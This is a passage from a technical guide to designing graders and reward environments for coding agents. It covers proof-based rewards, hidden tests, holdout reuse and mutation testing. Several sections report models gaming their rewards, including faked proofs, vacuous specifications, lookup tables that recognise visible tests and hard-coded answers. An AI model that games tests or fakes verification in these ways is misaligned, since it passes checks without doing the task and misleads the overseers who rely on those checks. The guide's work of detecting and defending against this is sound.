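A specification accepts some cases and rejects others, so the builder can test it on cases where the right verdict is known. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use four kinds of case. For `merge` they might look like this:

| Case | Right verdict | A faulty specification it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Input `[[1,2],[2,3]]` | accept | Precondition forbids shared endpoints |
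| Input `[[3,1]]` | reject | No precondition |
| Input `[[1,2],[2,3]]` with output `[[1,3]]` | accept | Postcondition requires as many intervals in the output as in the input |
| Input `[[1,2],[5,7]]` with output `[]` | reject | Postcondition requires only a sorted, disjoint output |

A computer cannot directly run a formula about every real number, so Agarwal and colleagues first use the verifier to try to prove the verdict for the particular case. If that fails, they compile the specification into ordinary code and run it, which works only if every "for all" ranges over a limited set. For `merge`, the endpoints and midpoints checked earlier would be such a set.

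In one study, AI agents were asked to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The specifications were tested on cases they should accept and cases they should reject. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants submit to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% on the cases to accept alone, so the cases to reject caught errors that the others missed. Asking a model to judge the specifications was less reliable than testing them. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

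A model that can solve a problem in code may still write a wrong specification for it. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, it solved 153 in Python.

The reward can also depend on whether a specification rejects wrong outputs. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. A model earned up to 0.5 for a specification that compiled and verified, and up to another 0.5 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejected. For example, a specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least as large as every element. It would verify, but it would also accept 100 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

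The whole reward is set to zero if the model changes the program or adds an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. It is also set to zero for vacuous conditions such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without this second rule, an empty specification that verified would earn more than a serious attempt that failed.

Huang and colleagues did not measure the effect of the safeguards separately, but removed other parts of the reward. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dropping the reward for rejecting wrong outputs lowered the share of them rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Dropping the verification requirement raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. With the full reward and eight attempts per program, a 7-billion-parameter model verified 16.8% of the programs in an unfamiliar benchmark, up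 from 11.2%.

Specifications in existing datasets need testing too. Huang and colleagues show a specification for a search function that is too weak. It requires only that a match exist whenever the function reports one, so a program that always reports "not found" satisfies it.

### Proving that a task is broken

Sometimes a task's description and its tests contradict each other, so a correct program cannot earn the reward. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to prove such contradictions before any agent starts work. One model writes an executable Lean specification from the description and the code, without seeing the tests. A second translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two so that each test's input fits the specification. Lean then checks that at least one test fails against the specification, which means every program that agrees with the specification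 must also fail that test. For instance, if a test for `merge` required `[[1,2],[2,3]]` to come back unchanged but the specification gave `[[1,3]]`, Lean could certify the conflict.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the conflicts and proved 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% of the tasks and returned "inconclusive" for the rest. A model judge wrongly cleared 39.8%. SpecGuard also reported a conflict in 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, and the judge did so in 2.3%. Some of these reports may be right, since OpenAI found many unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified.

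The proof applies to the Lean translations, which may misrepresent the original task. In a manual audit of 60 certified conflicts, 52 translations were faithful, two were weak and six were spurious. A verdict of "no conflict" does not prove that the task is sound. The specification also computes only one output for each input, so if a task allows several correct outputs, SpecGuard could flag a test that expects a different one. At about $0.26 per task, SpecGuard is still a cheap way to find tasks that a person should check.

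SpecGuard was also tested on 22 naturally occurring conflicts collected from GitHub projects. It proved eight and detected a ninth by running the specification.

### Rewarding progress towards a proof

Tan gave partial credit for compiling, which is weak evidence that a program is correct. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the share of proof obligations that the submission meets. It gives more weight to important obligations, such as postconditions when the model has to write the code. It fixes the list of obligations before the attempt begins, so that a model can't earn credit by adding a trivial invariant such as `true` and proving it.

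An integrity audit runs on every submission and takes precedence over the verifier. It first extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires an exact match with the original. It then searches for anything that makes the verifier accept an obligation without proof, such as an assumption, an axiom, an unfinished lemma, or an instruction to skip part of the program. The reward is

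s = Ω − A − 3F + 2V.

Here Ω is the weighted share of obligations met, from 0 to 1. A is 1 if the submission changed the specification, F is 1 if it faked part of the proof, and V is 1 if it verified and passed the audit. Each is otherwise 0. Submissions therefore rank as follows:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verifies the program honestly | 2 to 3 |
| Submits an honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
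| Changes the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Fakes part of the proof | −2 or less |

Without the penalty for submitting nothing, a model that usually fails might learn to stop trying.

Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs. When the model had to write both the code and the proof, training with partial credit raised the share of held-out tasks it verified from 66.1% to 93.5%, while a reward of 1 or 0 reached only 71.0%. When the model received correct code and had to write only the proof, the two rewards finished close together, at 76.7% and 75.2%. Partial credit evidently helps most when nearly every attempt fails, since the model can't learn from a group of attempts that all score zero. A second model, trained only to write proofs, also helped with the code-writing tasks, and without it the result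 was 88.7%. The researchers picked the best checkpoint of each run using the held-out tasks, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

The audit ensures that the specification is unchanged, but that doesn't help if the specification was already weak. Tan's filter kept only 294 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks in his collection, although it dropped some just for being easy.

Ma and colleagues also trained on SWE-Proof, which pairs real bug reports from Python projects with formal specifications. The verifier cannot handle the projects, so the agent writes and proves a separate, smaller program that captures the behaviour the fix should have. Training raised the share of held-out tasks verified from 56.3% to 100%. When the agent also had to fix the actual project, the small program verified in up to 88.1% of cases, but the fix passed the project's hidden tests in at most 72.5%, up from 59.6%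 before training. The proofs may therefore have helped, but in some of these attempts the proof was valid and the real fix still failed.

### What the builder still has to trust

The builder has to trust the proof checker as well as the specification. Misu and colleagues had to discard 64 results that the Java verifier OpenJML marked as verified while also reporting an internal error. Lean limits this risk by having a small kernel check every proof. Dafny requires trust in a larger system, including the translation into proof obligations and the solver. As with tests, the checker must run on a clean copy of the specification, outside the agent's control.

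A proof about source code also depends on the compiler translating the code faithfully and the verifier modeling the machine accurately. Misu and colleagues ran OpenJML with arithmetic that ignores overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for its storage. The `merge` specification assumes exact real numbers, but floating-point numbers include a special "not a number" value that is neither smaller nor larger than any other value, so sorting a list that contains it may not work. For programs that use files, networks or outside libraries, the specification has to include assumptions about how those behave, and the proof guarantees nothing where those assumptions are wrong.

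The `merge` specification also sets no limit on running time, so the grader still needs a timed test on a large input.

### Which tasks suit this approach

Proof-based rewards currently work best for self-contained functions that take and return values, when the requirements are short and exact. Sorting, operations on data structures, and encoding and decoding are good candidates. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, and longer specifications leave much more room for mistakes.

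SpecGuard's results give some idea of what models can formalise. SpecGuard certified conflicts in 63.4% of runs on tasks that involve only inputs and outputs, and in 68.5% of runs on tasks where the program also keeps state. The rate fell to 25.0% when the tests depended on elaborate set-up and to 17.8% when the specification needed a complicated algorithm. Biyani and Dvijotham excluded concurrency and side effects.

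So tests have to remain the main source of reward for most repository tasks, but proofs can still help indirectly. Tan describes how Amazon verified Cedar, its language for access rules, by writing a specification in Lean and testing the production Rust code against it. An environment builder could similarly prove one small reference program correct, then compare its outputs on fresh inputs with those of submissions in any language. The comparison would still cover only the inputs the grader tries, but the expected outputs would come from a program proven correct.

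## Keeping some tests hidden from the agent

For the many tasks that still depend on tests, the builder must decide which tests the agent may read. An agent that can read them all can write a program that passes those tests but does little else correctly. *Hidden tests*, which the grader uses but the agent cannot read, reject some of these programs, provided the test files stay outside the agent's sandbox. Researchers learned the importance of hiding tests years before language models could fix real software.

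### What program repair showed in 2015

GenProg was a well-known program for fixing bugs automatically. It took a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It guessed where the fault lay from the statements that the failing tests executed, then made random patches there by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the program. It scored each patch by a weighted count of the tests it passed, recombined the better patches, and repeated this until one passed every test or time ran out. Like an agent rewarded for passing tests, GenProg searched for whatever passed them, though it used no neural network.

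The developers of GenProg, a patch generation system, reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two bugs. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch gave the right outputs on the test inputs, because some tests checked only that the program exited with a success code. Of the 110 patches that did give the right outputs, 104 were equivalent to removing functionality. To show how little was needed to pass the tests, the researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correctly fixed three.

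Gabor and colleagues describe an early GenProg experiment that produced the same mistake as the always-empty `merge`. The task was to sort a list, but the tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg's program returned an empty list.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the faulty tests, added new ones that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found no patches. Few correct patches were within its reach, so better tests removed the false successes without leading it to correct patches. The same can happen in training. If the model never solves a task honestly, hidden tests give every attempt in the group a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from that task.

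Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting by giving each program two independent test suites. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students wrote for a first programming course. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. A tool generated most of the other from a reference solution, to exercise every branch of that solution. GenProg repaired programs using the first suite, and the researchers tested the repaired programs on the second. The median patch passed every test it was built against but only 75% of the held-out ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was more likely to break something than to fix it.

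GenProg's patches generalised better when it had more of the instructor's tests. They generalised much worse when it used tests generated from the reference solution instead. This favours deriving tests from a specification, although the comparison is slightly uneven because the held-out tests differed between the two groups of patches.

The students' own fixes overfitted too, although they never saw the instructor's tests and were told only how many their program passed. Some students had probably just missed a case, which can make a program pass one suite and fail another even if nobody tried to exploit the first.

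### The same test with language models

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, repeated the measurement on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug report, a model wrote a patch and, separately, a test, without seeing the project's own tests. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%.

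When a patch failed the generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. These revisions led to 22 more passing patches from Claude, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Ahmed and colleagues then stopped showing the model the test and its error output, and reported only whether the patch had passed. Of the 14 patches that passed under this setup, 8 still failed the hidden tests. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model can overfit to a test even when it is told only whether its patch passed.

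Both models are old, and some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since OpenAI later found many unfair tests in the same benchmark. But a newer estimate is similar. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened benchmark tests and found that about one in five accepted AI solutions on a popular leaderboard was wrong.

### Choosing which tests to show

Hiding every test would make many tasks unfair. Visible tests show the agent which function to write, what format the output should have and how to run the project's test suite, and a good engineer would want to run them. But the grader should not rely on them alone. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) drops training problems whose only test appears in the problem statement, because a model can pass by returning the answer printed there.

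Papers differ in how many tests they show the agent. For contest problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a method for building agents from a description of their behaviour, shows 40–70% of the tests. For each decision the agent must make, TDAD shows the main case and hides reworded versions, boundary values and metamorphic tests.

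The content of the hidden tests matters more than their number. Suppose the three original `merge` tests stay visible and the builder adds one hidden test. The table shows which of the four programs that earned full reward that test would reject.

| Hidden test | Input and expected output | Wrong programs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Another case like the visible ones | `[[2,4],[3,8]]` gives `[[2,8]]` | Lookup table |
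| A boundary case | `[[1,2],[2,3]]` gives `[[1,3]]` | Lookup table, shared endpoint missed |
| Several features at once | `[[8,9],[1,3],[3,6],[4,5]]` gives `[[1,6],[8,9]]` | All four |

The last input lists its intervals out of order and includes two that touch, one nested inside another, and a gap. A failure on this input does not show which requirement the program broke, so the builder still needs simpler tests for diagnosis.

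Hidden tests do not stop an agent from thinking about the grader. *The Verification Horizon* lists reasoning about hidden tests among the suspect behaviours it found in training, though this may be harmless if the agent concludes that it should handle more edge cases. The paper also lists a clearer example of overfitting, in which an agent working on the PHP date library Carbon added a branch to the program to suit the settings of a visible test.

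### Avoiding hidden requirements

A hidden test should reveal whether the program meets the stated requirements. If it adds a requirement of its own, correct solutions fail, and the agent cannot find out why. The builder can reduce this risk in several ways:

- Match each hidden test to a stated requirement, as with any other test.
- State every name, file path and output format that the tests rely on, or use it in a visible test.
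- Run the hidden tests on correct solutions by people or models that have seen neither the tests nor the reference solution.

Running hidden tests against the reference solution alone is a poor check, because tests written with that solution in view tend to copy its incidental choices. *SWE-ABS* generates tests for untested lines of the developers' fix, then uses a separate step to remove the tests' dependence on that fix. In one of its examples, a bug report for the web framework Django requires converting a password to a string before passing it to another program. The original test tried only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A hidden test with another kind of password is fair because it checks a requirement stated in the report.

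### SpecBench: testing features in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests of combined features to measure overfitting in large programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a system from starter code. The systems range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests then check whether the features work together.

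For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The specification warns that users will combine features, and a reference solution passes both suites. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests passed, the measured gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode, which they ran with several models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and used the visible tests to choose which version to keep. Nearly all the agents got almost full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, it averaged roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

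The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, according to the paper's summary. In the detailed analysis, the figure is about 27 points and describes the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The gap probably grows with size because the number of ways features can interact rises much faster than the number of features.

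Deliberate cheating was rare but could be extreme. In one run, Codex wrote a 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it used only the visible score to select programs. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

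Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That is too broad if the term implies intent, because a program that handles each feature but not their combinations may just be unfinished. Khalifa and colleagues say they do not treat a hidden-test failure alone as evidence of hacking. A program that fails both suites also has a gap of zero, so builders should look at the hidden score as well as the gap.

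The researchers had mixed results when they showed agents the kind of test that had been hidden, which checks features in combination. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and it barely changed on several other tasks. More informative tests evidently help an agent that could combine the features but had no reason to, and help much less if the agent can't combine them.

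A test suite can also miss a whole kind of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of over 900 programs, all of them valid. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled combined features well, and nearly all its failures came from compiling invalid programs that it should have rejected. If a task requires rejecting invalid input, some hidden tests should include invalid input.

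### Why EvilGenie found hidden tests less useful

Gabor and colleagues were less impressed with hidden tests in EvilGenie, their set of 154 contest problems. They hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and did not tell the agents. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one:

| What the submission turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
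| A rule of thumb that did not solve the whole problem | 3 |
| An honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an edge case | 1 |

Another three rules of thumb, all from Claude Code, passed every test. A GPT-5 judge that read only the problem and the finished program did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it wrongly flagged one submission from Codex or Claude Code and missed no known case of hacking. People reviewed the flagged submissions but only spot-checked the rest, so they may have missed a hack that escaped every method. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added very little to the judge.

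EvilGenie draws its hidden tests from the same collection as the visible ones, so they catch memorised answers but miss whatever the whole collection misses. If no test in the collection defeats a rule of thumb, a program that relies on it will still pass when a third of the tests are hidden. SpecBench's hidden tests instead use the program in ways that the visible tests never do, so they can reveal failures that the visible tests miss.

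The studies also measure different things. EvilGenie measures whether the agent cheated, and by that standard the four honest failures are errors of the method. A grader should still fail those solutions, because one that is too slow or misses an edge case should not earn full reward. Contest solutions are also easier to judge than a 30,000-line database, because a judge can read them in full. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems. It makes sense to use hidden tests to decide whether a program works and a judge to look for cheating in the programs that pass.

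### Why hidden tests wear out

Training gradually adapts a model to hidden tests it never reads, because those tests help decide its reward. Suppose a task asks whether a board of size n can be tiled, and ten hidden tests cover the sizes from 11 to 20. A program could store a yes or no for each size. If the reward is the share of tests passed, changing one stored answer at a time shows whether each change was right, and 11 submissions are enough to recover all ten answers. A model in training doesn't follow this procedure, but the update favours rollouts with more right answers. If the reward is 1 only when every test passes, a program with random answers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and a failure reveals almost nothing.

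Statisticians face the same problem with *holdout sets*, data that an analyst keeps aside to check a conclusion. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how quickly reuse can make a holdout set unreliable. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. Half the examples formed the holdout set. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set appeared to be over 63%, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

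Dwork and colleagues also bound the damage. Suppose that any wrong program chosen in advance has at most a probability β of passing a randomly drawn hidden suite. If earlier rewards have revealed k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of rewards, each leading to a particular next program. Adding up the chances gives

P(the next program is wrong but passes) ≤ 2^k β.

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a probability of 0.95^400, or about 1.2 in a billion, of passing 400 random ones. If the same hidden tests are reused, each pass-or-fail reward doubles the upper bound on the probability that the agent finds such a program that passes. The bound is about 1 in 800 after 20 rewards. After 30 it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. Two groups of 16 rollouts produce 32 rewards.

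The choice of reward changes how fast this happens. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) contrasts a reward of 1 or 0 with one equal to the share of tests passed. With 400 tests, the pass-rate reward can take 401 values and reveal up to 8.6 bits each time, so four rewards could exhaust the same guarantee. But it also gives the model something to learn from when no attempt passes every test.

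### How far the theory applies to training

The bound describes the worst case. A model in training learns from thousands of tasks at once and is unlikely to extract every available bit about any one of them, so a test suite may remain useful long after the guarantee stops holding. After that point, a builder can no longer assume that a passing score is as trustworthy as it was at first, but the bound does not predict when overfitting will begin.

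The guarantee also assumes that the tests are drawn at random. Inputs from a generator can meet this condition, but the few tests a developer wrote for one bug fix do not. Even with random inputs, the guarantee covers only the kinds of input that the generator produces.

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm makes a holdout set last much longer. It compares results on the training data and the holdout set. If they are close, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the holdout set. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and it stops after a fixed number of such cases. In their experiment, this prevented the false 63% result. However, Thresholdout estimates averages, while a coding reward usually depends on passing every test, and adding noise would sometimes lower the reward for correct programs.

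A simpler idea from the same paper is more useful to a builder. A check that almost always gives the same answer reveals little about the hidden tests. A thousand yes-or-no checks can produce 2^1000 different sequences of results, but if the builder stops after the second alarm, only about 500,000 are possible, or 19 bits of information. A hidden test set used only to raise a rare alarm therefore stays useful far longer than one that decides every reward.

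Tan's first training run with Dafny is a small example of a model overfitting to repeated problems. Over 13 passes, the average reward on training problems rose to 0.752, while on held-out problems it peaked at 0.581 and then fell to 0.539. The grader was a proof verifier, so the model was fitting the training problems and their specifications, not a hidden test suite. This was a single run, and the fall was small.

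### Rotating tests and keeping a final set

None of these studies compares schedules for replacing hidden tests during training, so the following rules rest on the mechanism:

- Draw new inputs for each group of rollouts wherever a generator and a sound oracle exist, and do not reuse them for later groups.
- For tasks with handwritten tests, prepare more than the grader needs and change the selection each time training returns to the task. Keep essential boundary cases in every selection, even if they wear out sooner.
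- Return only the final reward. Error messages and individual test results reveal much more, and an agent that can submit repeatedly within a rollout can use them straight away.
- From time to time, run recent submissions on new tests of the same kind and difficulty. If they pass the old tests noticeably more often than the new ones, retire the old tests. TDAD turns hidden tests that its agent fails into visible ones, which is also a sensible use for retired tests.

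The builder should also set aside a final evaluation set before training starts and never use it to compute rewards. It needs unused tests for some of the training tasks, to detect programs that overfit the grader, and new tasks, to detect a model that has memorised the old ones. Where possible, the new tasks should come from different projects from the training tasks, since two bug fixes in one project may share most of their code.

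People can also make the final set less reliable as a check. Each time someone uses its score to choose a checkpoint, adjust the reward or remove a task, the score becomes part of the training process, as it did when Ma and colleagues chose checkpoints. Builders should use a separate validation set for such decisions, use the final set only once the model and grader are fixed, and record each use. If the result leads them to change the model or the grader, those tests can move to the training or validation set, and the next final check needs new ones.

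## Measuring a test suite with deliberately planted bugs

Tests, hidden or visible, help only if wrong programs fail them. A builder can measure this before training by planting bugs in a correct program and counting how many the tests catch. The fail-then-pass check on repository tasks already does this with a single bug, the one the developers fixed. *Mutation analysis* uses as many bugs as the available compute allows. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) gave the main argument for it in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault, and a test that detects the fault *kills* the mutant.

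### From a correct program to a score

The builder works through five steps:

1. Start from a reference solution that passes every test.
2. Apply *mutation operators*, fixed rules that each make one small change, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, altering a constant or deleting a statement.
3. Throw away mutants that do not compile, and duplicates.
4. Run the whole suite on each remaining mutant, and count the mutant as killed if at least one test fails.
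5. Look for an input on which each survivor goes wrong. Add that input to the suite, confirm that the reference solution passes it, and run the mutants again.

For some survivors no such input exists. Suppose a mutant of `merge` sorts the intervals by starting point alone, where the original also uses the end to break ties. Two intervals with the same start always overlap, so `merge` joins them in either order and the result never changes. This is an *equivalent mutant*, which behaves exactly like the original. No test can kill it, so the score leaves it out:

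mutation score = K / (M − E),

where M is the number of mutants, K the number killed and E the number of equivalent ones.

E, the number of equivalent mutants, is hard to determine. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) pointed out in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that an automatic method for killing every non-equivalent mutant would also decide whether two programs are equivalent, since running both on the resulting tests would show whether they differ. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs in an ordinary language. Somebody therefore has to examine the surviving mutants, and until they finish, the score is known only as a range. If 80 of 100 mutants die, 12 survivors turn out to be real faults and 8 remain unexplained, the score lies between 80/100 (80%) and 80/92 (87%).

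### Mutants of `merge`

Three of the wrong programs from the beginning are mutants of the correct `merge`: one does not sort, one misses shared endpoints, and one overwrites the last end. The three visible tests (an overlap, a gap and the empty list) kill none of them, so the suite scores 0 out of 3. Adding three more tests raises the score.

| Added test | Expected output | No sort | Shared endpoint missed | End overwritten |
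|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[[5,7],[1,2]]` | `[[1,2],[5,7]]` | killed | survives | survives |
| `[[1,2],[2,3]]` | `[[1,3]]` | survives | killed | survives |
| `[[1,10],[2,3]]` | `[[1,10]]` | survives | survives | killed |

The suite of six now scores 3 out of 3. Each new test kills exactly one mutant, so dropping any of them would lower the score.

A full score shows only that the suite catches the mutants the builder tried. A fourth mutant compares the next interval with the first interval in the output instead of the last (`out[0][1]` in place of `out[-1][1]` in the `if` line). None of the six tests has more than two intervals, so the first output interval is also the last when the comparison runs, and the mutant passes them all. Even the four-interval hidden test that rejected all the earlier bugs misses this one, because its only gap comes at the end. The mutant fails when an overlap follows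 a gap. Given `[[1,2],[4,6],[5,8]]`, it leaves the last two intervals unjoined.

The lookup table is a worse problem. It stores six answers, returns `[]` for any other input, and passes all six tests. No single small change to `merge` produces it, so it isn't a mutant and doesn't affect the score.

### Two assumptions about mistakes

Mutation analysis relies on two assumptions. The first is the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which Budd and colleagues state formally, that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. If so, the tester has to rule out only the incorrect programs close to the correct one, but there are still too many to try because small mistakes can occur in any combination. Mutation analysis therefore also assumes DeMillo and colleagues' *coupling effect*, which is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. The effect holds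 for the first three faults in `merge`, since a program with any two of them, or all three, fails at least one of the added tests.

Tests that catch every planted bug can still miss other bugs. Budd and colleagues describe a program that checks four yes-or-no conditions and acts if the first and third have the same answer. Each mutant makes a rule depend on a condition it should ignore. Together, eight of the 16 possible inputs kill every mutant. But another program, which acts if the second and fourth conditions agree, gives the right result on those eight inputs and the wrong result on the other eight.

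That example is contrived, and the coupling effect may well be common in practice. The competent programmer hypothesis is the more doubtful assumption for a reward environment, because a model trained to pass tests may write a lookup table, which is far from the correct program. The mutation score measures how well the suite catches near misses. To test the suite against programs that are far from correct, the builder can write a few by hand and run them alongside the mutants. For most tasks, it takes minutes to write a table of the visible answers, a program that always returns the same value and a program that returns its input unchanged.

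### Evidence from real bugs

Researchers can test whether mutants stand in for the mistakes people make. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, and made 230,000 mutants of the corrected code. They mutated only the classes that each fix had touched, which is a sensible way to limit the work in repository tasks too.

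When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. Just and colleagues compared each suite with and without that test. For 73% of the bugs, the stronger suite also killed mutants that the weaker one missed, so a tester who had worked through the surviving mutants would have had a pointer to the missing test.

For the other 95 bugs, the new test killed no additional mutants. The researchers read each bug and concluded that better mutation operators would have covered 32 of them. Examples include two arguments in the wrong order, and a search for the first dot in a name where the program needed the last. They could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63.

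Part of the 73% comes from *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. A new test that reached previously untested code killed an average of 28 more mutants, but a simple coverage tool would have revealed that gap. When coverage stayed the same, the new test raised the score in 59% of cases and killed only two more mutants on average. With about 640 mutants per bug, two mutants change the score by 0.3 percentage points, so a suite that lacks the test that catches the bug can score almost the same as a suite that has it. This gives builders a strong reason to read the surviving mutants instead of relying only on a pass mark.

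The study also generated 35,141 test suites automatically, and a suite's mutation score was a better predictor than its coverage of whether it would detect the real bug. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seem to be harder to detect than real ones. A suite that misses some hand-written bugs may therefore be better than it looks. All of this evidence concerns accidental mistakes by human programmers. The experiments on trained models below partly address how far it applies to programs that a model writes under pressure to pass.

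### A check that misses one fault in six

The largest measurement of a grader already used for training concerns KernelBench, whose tasks ask for fast graphics-processor programs, called kernels. The official check runs the kernel and a trusted reference on five random inputs and compares every number in the two outputs. If the reference gives f and the kernel gives g, the check accepts the number when

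|g − f| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 |f|.

Some tolerance is necessary because computers round the results of arithmetic, and two correct kernels may round differently.

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used 124 fixed rules to plant 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 of the benchmark's problems. The benchmark's own references rely on closed libraries that outsiders cannot edit, so the researchers had a model write the correct kernels and kept only those that matched the references. They then removed altered kernels that did not compile, duplicated another or were equivalent to the original, which left 8,253.

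Some of these might still have been equivalent, so the researchers counted a fault only if they could find a *kill witness*, an input on which the faulty kernel fails and the correct one passes. They found witnesses for 7,384 faults. The official check caught 6,136 of those and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. If the faults without a witness are all real, it missed 25.7% of the full set.

| Kind of fault | Faults with a witness | Missed | Example |
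|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | Subtracting where the kernel should add |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Swapping two axes of a table |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | Breaking a tie the wrong way |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | Skipping the last few elements |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% | Not waiting for other threads to finish |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | Storing a running total in too few bits |

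The test suite misses these bugs for identifiable reasons. A graphics processor handles data in blocks, and the official inputs divide evenly into blocks, so the code for a partial block at the end never runs. A thread that fails to wait for the others seldom causes errors on small, regular workloads. The tolerance is deliberately loose enough to allow most losses of precision.

More random inputs would not have helped much because they all come from the range 0 to 1. A common step in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero, and no input from this range can reveal that a kernel leaves that step out.

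The tolerance can even let a kernel that does nothing pass. One problem asks for the *softmax* of 393,216 numbers, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025, but the check accepts any error up to 0.01, about 4,000 times that size. A kernel that returns all zeros therefore passes every official trial. The fixed part of the tolerance causes this, and the problem gets worse with longer lists because their shares are smaller.

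The check missed fewer than 10% of the faults in half of the problems, but 40–73% in the worst group, which consists mostly of problems that add up many numbers. A builder therefore needs the results for each problem, not just the average, to know which tasks to repair.

Du and colleagues also planted faults in 48 complete neural networks. The check missed at least 17.3% of the faults that had a witness, and the search for witnesses was much less thorough there. In networks that repeat the same kind of layer many times, later layers tend to mask an early error. About 90% of all distinct mutants survived in VGG-19, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which rescales its intermediate results.

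### Why harsher inputs can reject correct programs

Larger and stranger inputs may expose faults that ordinary ones hide, but with rounded arithmetic they can also make the check reject correct code. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. A kernel that adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order gets 0, while one that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. Both follow the mathematical definition, but the check allows a difference of only 0.02 here, so it would reject one of them.

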